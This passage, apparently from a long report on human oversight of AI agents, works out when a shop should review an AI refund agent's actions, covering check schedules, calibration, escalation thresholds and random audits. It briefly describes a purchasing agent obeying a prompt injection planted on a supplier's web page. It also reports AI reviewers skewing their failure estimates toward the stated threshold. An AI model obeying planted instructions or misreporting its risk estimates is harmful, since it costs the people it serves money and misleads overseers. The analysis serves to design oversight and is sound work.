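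The English experts were specialists who decided for themselves when to rest. They could stop when they felt their attention slipping, so we can't tell from the study what would have happened if they'd had to continue. A refund clerk with a steady queue and free choice of breaks looks more like these experts than like Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate was much lower late in a session. But if her manager sets a quota of 30 reviews an hour, she loses much of that freedom.

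The shop can measure how its own clerk's catch rate changes during a shift instead of using a curve from elsewhere. If it plants 100 wrong refunds early in her shifts and 100 late, spread over several weeks, it will usually detect a drop in her catch rate from 80% to 60%. It won't detect a drop to 75%, but a change that small would raise the threshold for an ordinary refund only from 0.63% to 0.67%.

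## Where in a long task should the checks go?

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a faulty kettle and the shop asks its agent to refund everyone who bought one. The agent works out which batch is faulty, lists the orders that contained it, removes customers who already have their money back, calculates each refund and sends the payments. If it misreads the batch number, it will refund the wrong customers even if it does the other four steps perfectly.

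The one-action rule, which compares p with c/L, fails here in two ways. First, small error probabilities add up. In a job with twenty steps, each with a 0.4% chance of going wrong, no step reaches the shop's 0.5% threshold and triggers a review, but the finished work has a 7.7% chance of being wrong. If a wrong result costs $400, the expected loss is about $31. The shop can correct this by using the probability that anything has gone wrong so far, which passes 0.5% after the second step.

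The rule also doesn't account for timing. A clerk who spots the wrong batch number straight away only has to change one line. If she spots it after the agent has calculated the refunds, she has to search the log for the mistake, and the agent has to redo everything that followed. A check after every step would avoid the search but take up far more of her time.

### What a late check costs

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model this trade-off in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people went through the same four stages. They confirmed whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by reading the agent's history from the start, corrected the agent by telling it what to do instead, and waited while it redid the work from the wrong step.

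In the model, each stage takes a certain amount of time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The confirmation happens in any case. If there is no mistake, the task continues from step j. If the first mistake is at step m, the user inspects m − i steps to find it and corrects it, and the agent redoes the j − m + 1 steps from m to j. The task then continues from step m − 1, the last step known to be right. If R(i) is the expected remaining time and each stage takes the same time at every step, a check after step j gives

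T(i, j) = confirm + P(no mistake) × R(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + R(m − 1)].

The sum covers every m from i + 1 to j, and R(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all choices of j. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under every schedule. Correction time doesn't affect the best schedule either, because each step has to succeed once on top of correct work, and the expected number of failures before that is the same wherever the checks are.

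### Five steps, solved backwards

Because R(i) depends on what happens later, the calculation starts at the last step and works back. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps whose success probabilities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time, and the example leaves out correction time. The steps could be those of the kettle recall, though the agent would be much less reliable than the one that handles ordinary refunds.

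Once the user has verified step 4, the only remaining choice is to check after step 5. That step fails 15% of the time, and the user then inspects one step, the agent redoes it, and another check is due:

R(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + R(4)), so R(4) = 1.53.

After verifying step 3, the user can check after both remaining steps, which takes 1.53 units for each, or 3.06 in total. The alternative is a single check after step 5. There is a 15% chance that the first mistake is at step 4 and a 12.75% chance that it is at step 5, so

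R(3) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + R(3)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53), so R(3) = 2.39.

The single check is better. Repeating the comparison for the earlier steps gives the whole schedule:

| Last verified step | Best next check | Expected remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

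The agent should therefore stop for a check after step 2 and again after step 5. This takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 8.96 for a check after every step and 9.68 for checks only at the end. If the user finds that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the next check comes after step 3 instead of step 5, because the agent has to repeat step 2 and the model still gives the repeat a 30% chance of failing. That seems pessimistic, since the user has just explained the mistake.

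Getting the number of checks about right gives most of the benefit, and their exact positions matter less. Moving the first check to after step 1 raises the expected time only to 7.77, and moving it to after step 3 raises it to 8.00. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules with checks at random points, running each schedule 5,000 times. Too few or too many checks wasted a lot of time, but the best random schedules were only slightly slower than the calculated ones.

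The best number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, but only a single check at the end when each step succeeded 99% of the time. A single check at the end would also be best for the five-step recall if every step succeeded 98% of the time, with an expected time of 1.71 units. Checks should be further apart when confirming takes longer, and closer together when diagnosing or redoing takes longer. They should also be closer together around unreliable steps.

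### A trial with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. In each domain, every participant used two formats, one with checks at the calculated points and one with a single check at the end. Average completion time was 13.54% shorter with intermediate checks (228.86 seconds) than with the end check (264.70 seconds). Intermediate checks were preferred by 39 participants (81%), and the end check by 7.

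Nearly all of the time saved came from early mistakes. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake was early and 2% when it was in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it was late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to think about.

The researchers planted a mistake in every task in this comparison. At the success rates they assumed, such as 87.5% for each of eight shopping steps, an agent would finish about a third of its tasks without a mistake, and the extra checks would only add time to those. Other tasks would contain several mistakes. The 13.54% is a fair estimate for tasks with one mistake, but it doesn't measure how much time users would save over a whole week. The trial also didn't test the calculated schedule against a simple alternative such as a check every four steps, and the simulations suggest the difference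 would be small.

### Mistakes that people miss or can't undo

The model assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong and that a user who checks always notices a mistake. In the researchers' own observations, however, participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 sessions with commercial agents. Some of these cases were ambiguous, such as a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport nearby.

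An intermediate check that misses an error can be worse than no check. The model treats everything before a passed check as correct, so any later search for an error starts after that check. If the clerk approves the wrong batch number after step 2 and the refund total looks odd at the end, she will search steps 3 to 5 and find nothing wrong.

The model also counts time as the only loss and assumes that any step can be redone. If step 5 of the recall sends the money, a check after step 5 is too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should include financial and other harms, and should require a check for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. In the five-step example, a compulsory check after step 4 would raise the expected time from 7.51 to 7.95 units, a small increase for a chance to stop the payments. That check wouldn't catch mistakes in the payment step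 itself. To catch those, the clerk has to see the exact payments at an approval gate before the agent sends them.

### When unreviewed errors spread

Errors can also build on each other in work that has no fixed sequence of steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above market price before the monthly review.

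The book's propagation model chooses what share of an agent's actions should go unreviewed. Call this share a, and let h be the expected harm from one unreviewed action if errors don't spread. For the refund agent, h is pL. The harm per unreviewed action rises to h(1 + βa) because errors feed into other actions that nobody reviews, and β measures how strongly they do so. The average cost per action is then

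C(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The first term is the cost of reviews and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. To find the cheapest share, one sets the derivative with respect to a to zero:

−c + h + 2βha = 0, so a* = (c − h) ÷ (2βh).

The second derivative, 2βh, is positive whenever errors spread, so a* is a minimum. It is usable only if it lies between 0 and 1, which requires h < c < h(1 + 2β).

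If errors don't spread, β is zero and the cost is c + (h − c)a. This is a straight line, so its lowest point is at one end. The one-action rule therefore applies, and the shop should review everything or nothing. When errors spread, the line curves upwards because each additional unreviewed action also makes the others more harmful. Skipping the first few reviews can then save money even though skipping the last few doesn't.

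Suppose the refund agent has improved so that only 0.25% of its refunds are wrong. The expected harm h is then $1, half the cost of a review, and without propagation the shop should review nothing. If β is 1.5, the value the book uses in its illustrations, a* is one third, so the shop should review two refunds out of three:

| Share reviewed | Review cost | Expected harm | Total per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
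| All | $2.00 | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| Two thirds | $1.33 | $0.50 | $1.83 |
| None | $0.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

With this β, reviewing only some refunds is best when the error probability is between 0.125% and 0.5%. At the original 2%, the shop should still review everything.

The book says that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, and its own illustration contains an error. It recommends leaving 78% of actions unreviewed when the expected harm is a third of the review cost, but the formula gives 67% (78% is right for a ratio of 0.3). A more serious limitation is that the model treats all actions as alike, so it gives the number of reviews but not where they should go. In the recall, reviewing the batch number protects every later refund, while reviewing the last payment protects only that payment. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error. The model is a good argument for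 partial review, but a shop couldn't use it to set a quota without first measuring how its own errors spread.

### Automated tests and reruns before people

Some checks don't need a person. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) examines what to do when an automated test fails at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The failure may be a regression, meaning a developer's latest change broke something, or intermittent, meaning the test sometimes fails for no lasting reason. The system can mark the failure as intermittent, undo the change, or escalate to a developer.

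Escalating takes 15 minutes of a developer's time. Marking a real regression as intermittent wastes two hours, and backing out a harmless change wastes one. If b is the probability of a regression, the expected loss is 2b hours for marking the failure intermittent, 1 − b hours for backing out the change, and a quarter of an hour for escalating. Marking therefore loses the least time when b is below 12.5%, backing out when b is above 75%, and escalating in between.

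The system can also rerun the test first. At the paper's prices, an escalation costs $16.11, while a half-hour rerun on a Linux machine costs 18 cents. Suppose b is 30%, a real regression always fails again, and an intermittent failure passes the rerun 70% of the time. The rerun then passes in 49% of cases, and nobody needs to investigate. In the other 51%, b rises to 59% and a developer investigates. The average cost, including the rerun, falls from $16.11 to $8.40.

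If b starts at 1%, one more failure raises it only to about 3%. The system would still mark the test as intermittent, so a single rerun can't change how the test is marked. But three more failures in a row would raise b from 1% to 27%, so a plan that allows several reruns could still be worthwhile.

Vatsa and Eiers compared several policies on 169 failures for which all the rerun results were known:

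| Policy | Average cost per failure |
|---|---|
| Rerun once, then escalate if it fails again | $13.23 |
| Plan two moves ahead | $14.16 |
| Choose as if all doubt will vanish after one move | $16.49 |
| Treat the likelier explanation as certain | $32.79 |

Sending every failure straight to a developer would cost $16.11, so the simplest policy saves about 18%. The simplest policy's advantage over the two-move planner could easily be chance. The policy in the third row never pays for a rerun, because it assumes the answer is about to arrive anyway. These failures weren't a random sample, since Mozilla had already rerun each one at least twice. Its staff may also have used those results to label the failures. The planner was cheaper than the simplest policy when the researchers simulated the missing results for a larger set, but they don't count this as evidence because a simulation can favour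 a particular method.

Reruns help here because intermittent failures are partly random, whereas a second look at a convincing forgery would probably fail too. A rerun must also be harmless, and repeating a payment would send the money twice. For held refunds, the shop would do better with an automated lookup that costs 10 cents and correctly settles 60% of them. The clerk would then check only the other 40%, and the average cost of checking a held refund would fall from $2 to 90 cents.

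When several quick checks are available, a classical rule is to start with the one that has the highest chance of finding the fault per unit of effort. Vatsa and Eiers illustrate it with a phone-support agent that has three possible faults to look for. The chances of finding them are 75%, 50% and 50%, and the checks take one, one and two customer replies. Following the rule took 21 replies over eight past cases, while the other orders took between 22 and 30. But in their full phone-support test, the order made little difference, and making every relevant check mattered more. An agent solved 102 of 114 cases with the calculated order, 103 with the order in the support manual and 97 with a random order.

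Fast automated tests also change the best schedule for the kettle recall. If a test could check each result in a tenth of a unit of time and never missed a mistake, the agent should run it after every step, which would cut the expected time from 7.51 units to 3.27. A real test could confirm that the batch number exists and that no customer is listed twice. It probably couldn't check whether the agent had understood the recall notice, so the clerk should compare the batch number with the notice before the agent lists any orders.

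## How well can the probability that an action is wrong be estimated?

Every threshold so far has treated the error probability p as known, but a proposed refund doesn't arrive with its p attached. The shop can estimate it in four ways, and each has its own weakness:

- Ask the agent how sure it is. Agents often overstate this.
- Have a separate model score each refund. The score may contain too little information to change the decision.
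- Run the agent's investigation several times and see how often the runs agree. If the agent misreads a receipt the same way every time, the runs will agree on the wrong answer.
- Count past errors among similar refunds. Rare errors take a long time to count, and the count goes out of date when the agent or the fraud changes.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the agent states that a refund has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, when the true chance is 2%. The expected loss appears to be 80 cents, less than the $2 cost of review, so the shop pays the refund without review. The real expected loss is $8, so the shop is $6 worse off on average than if it had asked the clerk. If the agent makes this mistake on all 1,000 refunds in a day, the shop misses out on the entire $6,000 that a perfect clerk would have saved it.

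| Stated p | True p | What the shop does | Best choice | Average cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | Pays | Review | $6.00 |
| 0.4% | 0.6% | Pays | Review | $0.40 |
| 2% | 0.2% | Reviews | Pay | $1.20 |
| 2% | 40% | Reviews | Review | $0.00 |

In the first three rows, the cost is $400 times the distance between the true p and the 0.5% threshold. The stated figure affects the cost only through whether it is above or below the threshold. In the first row, a stated 0.49% would also have cost $6, and a stated 0.51% would have cost nothing.

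Vatsa and Eiers prove more generally that an estimation error increases the expected loss only if a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true probability. Mozilla's thresholds for a failed test are 12.5% and 75%, so an estimate of 30% when the true probability is 50% does not change the decision. An estimate of 80% when the true probability is 70% makes the system undo a change it should have escalated, which wastes three minutes of developer time on average.

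Rough estimates can be good enough when the thresholds are that far apart. In a simulated coding task, Vatsa and Eiers asked a language model for the probabilities and let a standard algorithm choose the actions. The algorithm chose as well as it did with the true probabilities, and better than the model did when it chose the actions itself. The refund shop has a harder problem because it has to distinguish 0.2% from 2%.

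Large underestimates of p cost more when the clerk makes mistakes. If she catches 80% of wrong refunds and rejects 5% of correct ones, the shop should refuse any refund whose p is above 17%. Sending her the refund in the last row would then cost an average of $22.60 more than refusing it.

### Good calibration on average

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A common measure of it is the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between the stated and observed rates across groups of predictions with similar stated probabilities, with larger groups given more weight.

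A small average calibration error can still be expensive. Suppose that each day the agent marks 900 refunds as 0.2% likely to be wrong and 100 as 18% likely. It predicts about 20 wrong refunds in total, and 20 are wrong, but 9 of them are in the first group and 11 in the second. The true rates are 1% and 11%, so the calibration error is only 1.4 percentage points. The 0.8-point gap in the large group costs $2 per refund, or $1,800 a day, while the seven-point gap in the small group costs nothing because the shop reviews those refunds either way.

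*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* advises checking calibration before choosing a threshold, and says its broad results should hold if the probabilities are mildly miscalibrated. The refund agent's threshold of 0.5% leaves much less room for calibration error.

Training an agent to state better probabilities runs into the same difficulty. A *proper scoring rule* gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the action was wrong and 0 if it wasn't. Stating 0.2% when the true probability is 2% worsens the average Brier score by about 0.0003. Stating 50% when it is 60% worsens the score by 0.01, about thirty times as much, although that mistake costs the shop nothing. An agent can therefore have an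 excellent Brier score and still make the errors that cost the shop money.

### Agents that decide when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose theorem on the escalation threshold appeared earlier, also measured when language models escalate. They asked eight models from four families to predict decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. Each case came with a hint about how accurate a prediction would be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose between acting on it and escalating to a person.

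The researchers defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. GPT-5-mini's threshold was about 53%, while that of GPT-5-nano, from the same family, was 91%. Two models had thresholds over 100%, meaning that the fitted line put their escalation rate above one half even at perfect accuracy.

The basic prompt stated no costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself, but each implies a relative cost for mistakes. A threshold of 53% accuracy makes sense if a mistake costs about twice as much as an escalation, and a threshold of 91% makes sense if it costs about 11 times as much. A mistake by the refund agent costs 200 times as much as an escalation, so relying on the model's default threshold could be very expensive.

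To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and measured how often the model escalated. They then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. This measure is indirect, since a model might also escalate less for some other reason when the hint is missing.

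GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Averaging across conditions hides these errors because they nearly cancel out, leaving an average estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%.

Two changes to the prompt helped. The researchers told the models that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold, and let them reason longer before answering.

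| Share of choices that minimised expected cost | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

These scores show how often a model correctly compared p with 75%. They don't show how well the models estimate p, because the hint gave them its value. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini got the comparison wrong about one time in eight, whereas a line of ordinary code would always get it right.

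The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B to copy the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. It then made the right choice in nearly 100% of cases, including on a task it wasn't trained on. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At very high or very low cost ratios, any figure in that range leads to the same choice. At a ratio of four, where the threshold lies at the edge of the range, it scored between 48% and 68%, not much better than chance.

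With the refund agent's ratio of 200, the trained model would send every refund to the clerk if it had to guess its own accuracy. Training taught it to apply the rule, but the shop would still have to supply p, the probability that a refund is wrong.

### Probabilities that change with the stated cost

A refund with a 2% chance of being wrong has that chance whether the mistake would cost $400 or $4,000. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep their estimates of the probability of a mistake separate from its penalty. They used 720 proposed code patches, half of which had failed their tests. Four AI reviewers each estimated the probability that a patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. They did this under two prompts that differed only in the penalties for mistakes and the stated threshold. In one, both kinds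 of mistake carried the same penalty. In the other, the penalty for accepting a bad patch was ten times that for rejecting a good one, and the prompt gave the matching threshold of 9.1%.

Changing the cost moved the reported probability by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. Much of this was noise, since the reviewers also gave different answers to the same prompt. After the researchers subtracted that variation, the shift was between 2.0 and 6.8 points, and clearly above zero for three of the four reviewers. The noise and the remaining shift are both much larger than a threshold of 0.5%, so either could move an estimate across it.

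The direction of the shift is also worrying. In a smaller matched test, three of the four reviewers reported lower failure probabilities on average when the loss from a bad patch increased, and the fourth's estimates barely changed. One of the three, from Mistral, gave exactly the threshold as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases where the other evidence was reassuring, and in none of the matching cases where the prompt didn't contain the threshold.

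These shifts made the decisions worse. If rejecting a good patch counts as a loss of 1, rejecting everything would have produced a loss of 1 per pair of patches. The reviewers' own decisions under the high-cost prompt produced losses between 1.4 and 3.7 per pair. When Kudum and colleagues applied the same 9.1% threshold to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, the loss fell to between 1.0 and 1.1. The rule then accepted at most 2.25% of patches, so it did little more than reject everything, but the drop still shows that mentioning the costs had made the estimates worse.

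The shop should therefore ask for the probability without mentioning what a mistake would cost, and apply the threshold in code. This is consistent with the finding that stating costs improved escalation choices, because the models in that case already had the probability and only needed to use it.

Kudum and colleagues also tried a separate risk model, called a monitor. Its scores were more accurate than those of three of the four reviewers, but still weak. When they turned its score into a simple warning, it flagged 54.5% of the bad patches in the test set and 35% of the good ones. On refunds with a 2% error probability, a warning from such a monitor would raise p to 3.1%, and a clear result would lower it to 1.4%. The clerk should review the refund in either case, so the monitor would have no value to the shop. For a clear result to lower p to 0.5%, the monitor would have to be right about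 80% of the time on both good and bad refunds.

In this study, the combined system accepted 58% to 68% of patches when the two losses were weighted equally and none when they were weighted ten to one. With a better reviewer or monitor, it could accept some patches even at high ratios. Half the patches were bad by design, so the system would probably be more useful in a real project with fewer bad patches.

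### Telling the wrong answers from the right ones

A shop can correct for an agent's consistent overconfidence. If the agent gives some refunds a 0.2% chance of being wrong, but 2% of them turn out to be wrong, the shop can treat that estimate as 2%. This correction can't help if the agent gives good and bad refunds the same estimate, so the agent also needs to give wrong refunds higher estimates than correct ones.

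The AUROC is the usual measure of how well an agent's confidence ranks its answers. It is the chance that the agent stated higher confidence in a randomly picked correct answer than in a randomly picked wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would score 50%. In *READY or Not*, 16 AI systems answered 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Their AUROCs ranged from 56% to 71%, and more accurate systems were no better at ranking their own answers.

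GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were nearly equally accurate in the study, but reaching the same reliability required reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its mistakes were more concentrated among its low-confidence answers, as shown by its AUROC of 68%, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

The exact gap between the two is less certain than it looks, partly because some systems used so few confidence levels that moving the cutoff by one level sent many more cases to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 and was equally accurate on the cases used to set the cutoffs, yet it needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable cutoff overshot the target. The gap also depends on the assumption that human review succeeds 90% of the time.

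Coarse confidence levels would be a serious problem at the refund shop, where the review threshold is a 0.5% chance of error. An agent that reports whole percentages can go above 99.5% confidence only by reporting 100%. Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, and one of them used only five different values. Even in the half of cases where each system was most confident, between 16.3% and 25.5% of the answers were wrong. These results come from medical audits, which are much harder than most refunds, but stated confidence this unreliable couldn't justify skipping a review at the shop's threshold.

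The researchers chose each cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Only 46% of the cutoffs that just met the target on the first half passed the statistical test on the second. When the researchers aimed five points above the target, 95% passed. A shop that tunes its threshold on last month's refunds should leave a similar margin.

### Confidence during a long task

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five openly available models to state their confidence after every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs ended in a correct answer. By the end, it had fallen to 65%, still far too high.

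The ranking improved more than the calibration did. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from about 60% at the halfway point to 85% at the end. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way agents search, often dropping one line of enquiry and starting another, so that confidence in the first has little to do with the final answer. In coding tasks, where early steps change files and constrain later ones, the AUROC at halfway was higher, at 66% to 78%, although the test covered only three models.

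Calling the clerk whenever confidence dips in the middle of a job would work badly for research tasks. Of the runs below 90% confidence at the halfway point, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. Applying the same threshold at the end caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. The refund agent only reads records until it proposes a payment, so the shop should ask for its confidence at that point.

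Other research tries to make confidence in long tasks more useful:

- *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence tend to make agents severely overconfident, while tools for verifying a result keep their confidence closer to the truth. If this holds for refunds, the agent's confidence should be more trustworthy after a duplicate-payment check than after it has read a customer's story.
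- *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates the chance of success from the whole run, including how confidence changed between steps. Li and colleagues found that combining several signals did no better than stated confidence alone, though they tried a simpler set.
- *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains the confidence at each step against the final outcome, using a proper scoring rule, and reports that this gives a reliable early signal. Li and colleagues didn't train their models in this way, so the two results can both be right.

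Agents may ignore useful evidence of their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI model read the full logs of 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the log had contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate checker that reads the log might catch more of these mistakes. But the study covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often such a checker would flag a run that was going well.

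Running the whole task several times and measuring how much the answers vary is another way to estimate p, though it takes more computation. Li and colleagues ran each question eight times. On two of their three sets of questions, this variation predicted failure less well than asking the agent for its confidence at the end of one run. On the third, a set of expert-level exam questions, it did slightly better.

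*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a version that uses fewer samples. The system stops sampling answers once one label is clearly ahead, and escalates the case if it reaches the sample limit first. The refund shop could rerun the agent's investigation in the same way, provided that no run sends any money. But eight matching answers can't establish that p is below 0.5%.

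### Past errors and moving thresholds

Past error rates avoid overconfidence, but the shop needs many refunds to measure a small p. If it checks n similar refunds and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. It would therefore need 600 refunds without an error to show that a type of refund is below the 0.5% threshold. A narrow category, such as cracked machines with no return, might take months to reach that number, while a broad one would get there sooner but mix safe refunds with risky ones.

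The records also have to cover refunds that nobody reviewed, which requires random audits. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds that a single human verdict per case generally can't establish the true accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are.

If costs change, the shop may need to move its threshold, but it doesn't need new data to do so. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) calculates a separate escalation threshold for each step of a task by working backwards from the end, much like the schedule of checks for the kettle recall. When prices or time limits change, the developer repeats this quick calculation and keeps the same probability model. This works only while the probabilities remain accurate.

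If the agent's reliability changes, the shop has to learn from new outcomes. One simple method is to adjust the cutoff on the agent's stated p each time someone reviews a refund just above the cutoff. The shop raises the cutoff by one small unit if the refund was correct and lowers it by 199 units if it was wrong. These changes balance when one in 200 refunds near the cutoff is wrong, which is the 0.5% threshold. The method doesn't require the agent to be calibrated, as long as it gives riskier refunds higher scores.

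Counting errors near the cutoff is slow, though. If 20 refunds a day fall near the cutoff, the shop should expect one wrong refund every ten days when the cutoff is in the right place. If a software update quadruples the error rate overnight, there will be a wrong refund every two and a half days, and the manager will need to see several before they can tell the change from bad luck. After any update to the agent, it would be safer to lower the cutoff immediately and raise it again as the evidence comes in.

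## How can random audits measure errors among actions nobody reviewed?

Suppose the clerk reviews only refunds with a stated error probability above 0.5%. After a month, the shop has her verdict on every refund above that cutoff but none below it. Judging by its records, the agent's scores would seem to have flagged every wrong refund, even if the agent had given a hundred convincing forgeries a score of 0.1% and the shop had paid them all.

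A manager who uses these records to adjust the threshold can check whether refunds with an estimated 2% chance of error are wrong 2% of the time. For refunds estimated at 0.1%, which nobody reviewed, she has to assume that the same pattern holds. Complaints won't reveal many of these errors, because customers seldom report receiving money they weren't owed.

### Selective labels

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which the outcome is known only for cases where an earlier decision revealed it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and gives an example from his consulting work for a company that made very small loans. The company learned whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approved the loan. It could therefore test an AI system on approved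 loans that the system would have refused, but not on refused applications that the system would have approved.

Without further assumptions, the company can only calculate bounds for those cases, by supposing first that every such borrower would have repaid and then that every one would have defaulted. These bounds can be wide. If, out of 10,000 requests, a new version of the refund agent would pay 300 that the shop now refuses, anywhere from none to all of those 300 payments could be wrong. The agent's overall error rate is therefore uncertain by three percentage points, which is six times the review threshold.

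*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if people always make the decision that hides the outcome for some type of case, that type never appears in the labelled data. A model trained on that data can only extrapolate to such cases, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't help.

The shop can check its unreviewed decisions more easily than the lender can, because it has already paid those refunds and a clerk can still investigate some of them. The lender would have to make loans it expected to lose money on to find out whether they would be repaid. Nobody can observe some outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about how patients would have recovered after cardiac arrest in such cases.

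### The same gap in medical tests

Medicine has a closely related problem called *verification bias*, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Doctors usually order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only when a cheaper test looks abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented example with 500 patients:

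| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Begg and Greenes's correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to everyone in that group, which lowers the scan's estimated detection rate to 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

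The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose those 40 patients because they looked ill, the estimate of 50 missed cancers is too high. The estimate also depends on only five cancers found among the 40. The corrected catch rate would be 77% if the biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none.

Researchers have often overlooked this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from the late 1970s, 26% of which had verification bias that the researchers hadn't recognised.

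The closest medical equivalent of a random audit is a prostate cancer trial in which men had a biopsy at the end whatever their blood test showed. Doctors had traditionally ordered a biopsy when the blood level of a protein called PSA was above 4 nanograms per millilitre. According to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*, the trial suggested that about 15% of men below that level, with a normal physical examination, had cancer, and no PSA level was low enough to rule it out.

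Biopsies also miss cancers. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a cadaver study in which a 12-needle biopsy found only 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, though it found 80% of the clinically significant ones. Refund auditors miss errors too, so a clean audit is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it would be if they caught every error.

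### What 600 clean audits can show

If the shop audits 600 randomly chosen refunds and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate, p, is below the 0.5% threshold. The chance of finding no errors in 600 refunds is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when p is 0.5% and smaller when p is higher.

The shortcut, 3/n, is called the *rule of three*. Lonkar gives the exact upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and calculates that it takes 2,995 clean cases to show that an error rate is below 0.1%. One bad refund among the 600 would raise the bound from 0.5% to 0.79%, and the shop would need about 950 audits in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 0.5%.

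All of this assumes that the auditor notices every error. If she catches only a share d, the chance that she finds an error in any one refund is pd. The audit then puts a bound on pd, and the bound on p is 1/d times as large:

| Auditor's catch rate | Upper bound after 600 clean audits | Clean audits needed for a bound of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 600 |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1,200 |
| 13.6% | 3.7% | 4,400 |

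The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. If an auditor catches errors at that rate, 600 audits that find no errors are still consistent with an expected loss of almost $15 per refund.

The rule also assumes that the refunds are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template can all be wrong for the same reason, so treating them as separate trials understates the uncertainty. The formula that converted nine AI judges into 2.2 independent votes gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the 600 refunds came in 60 batches of ten and errors within a batch had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide as much information as about 214 independent refunds, and the bound would be 1.4%.

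### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

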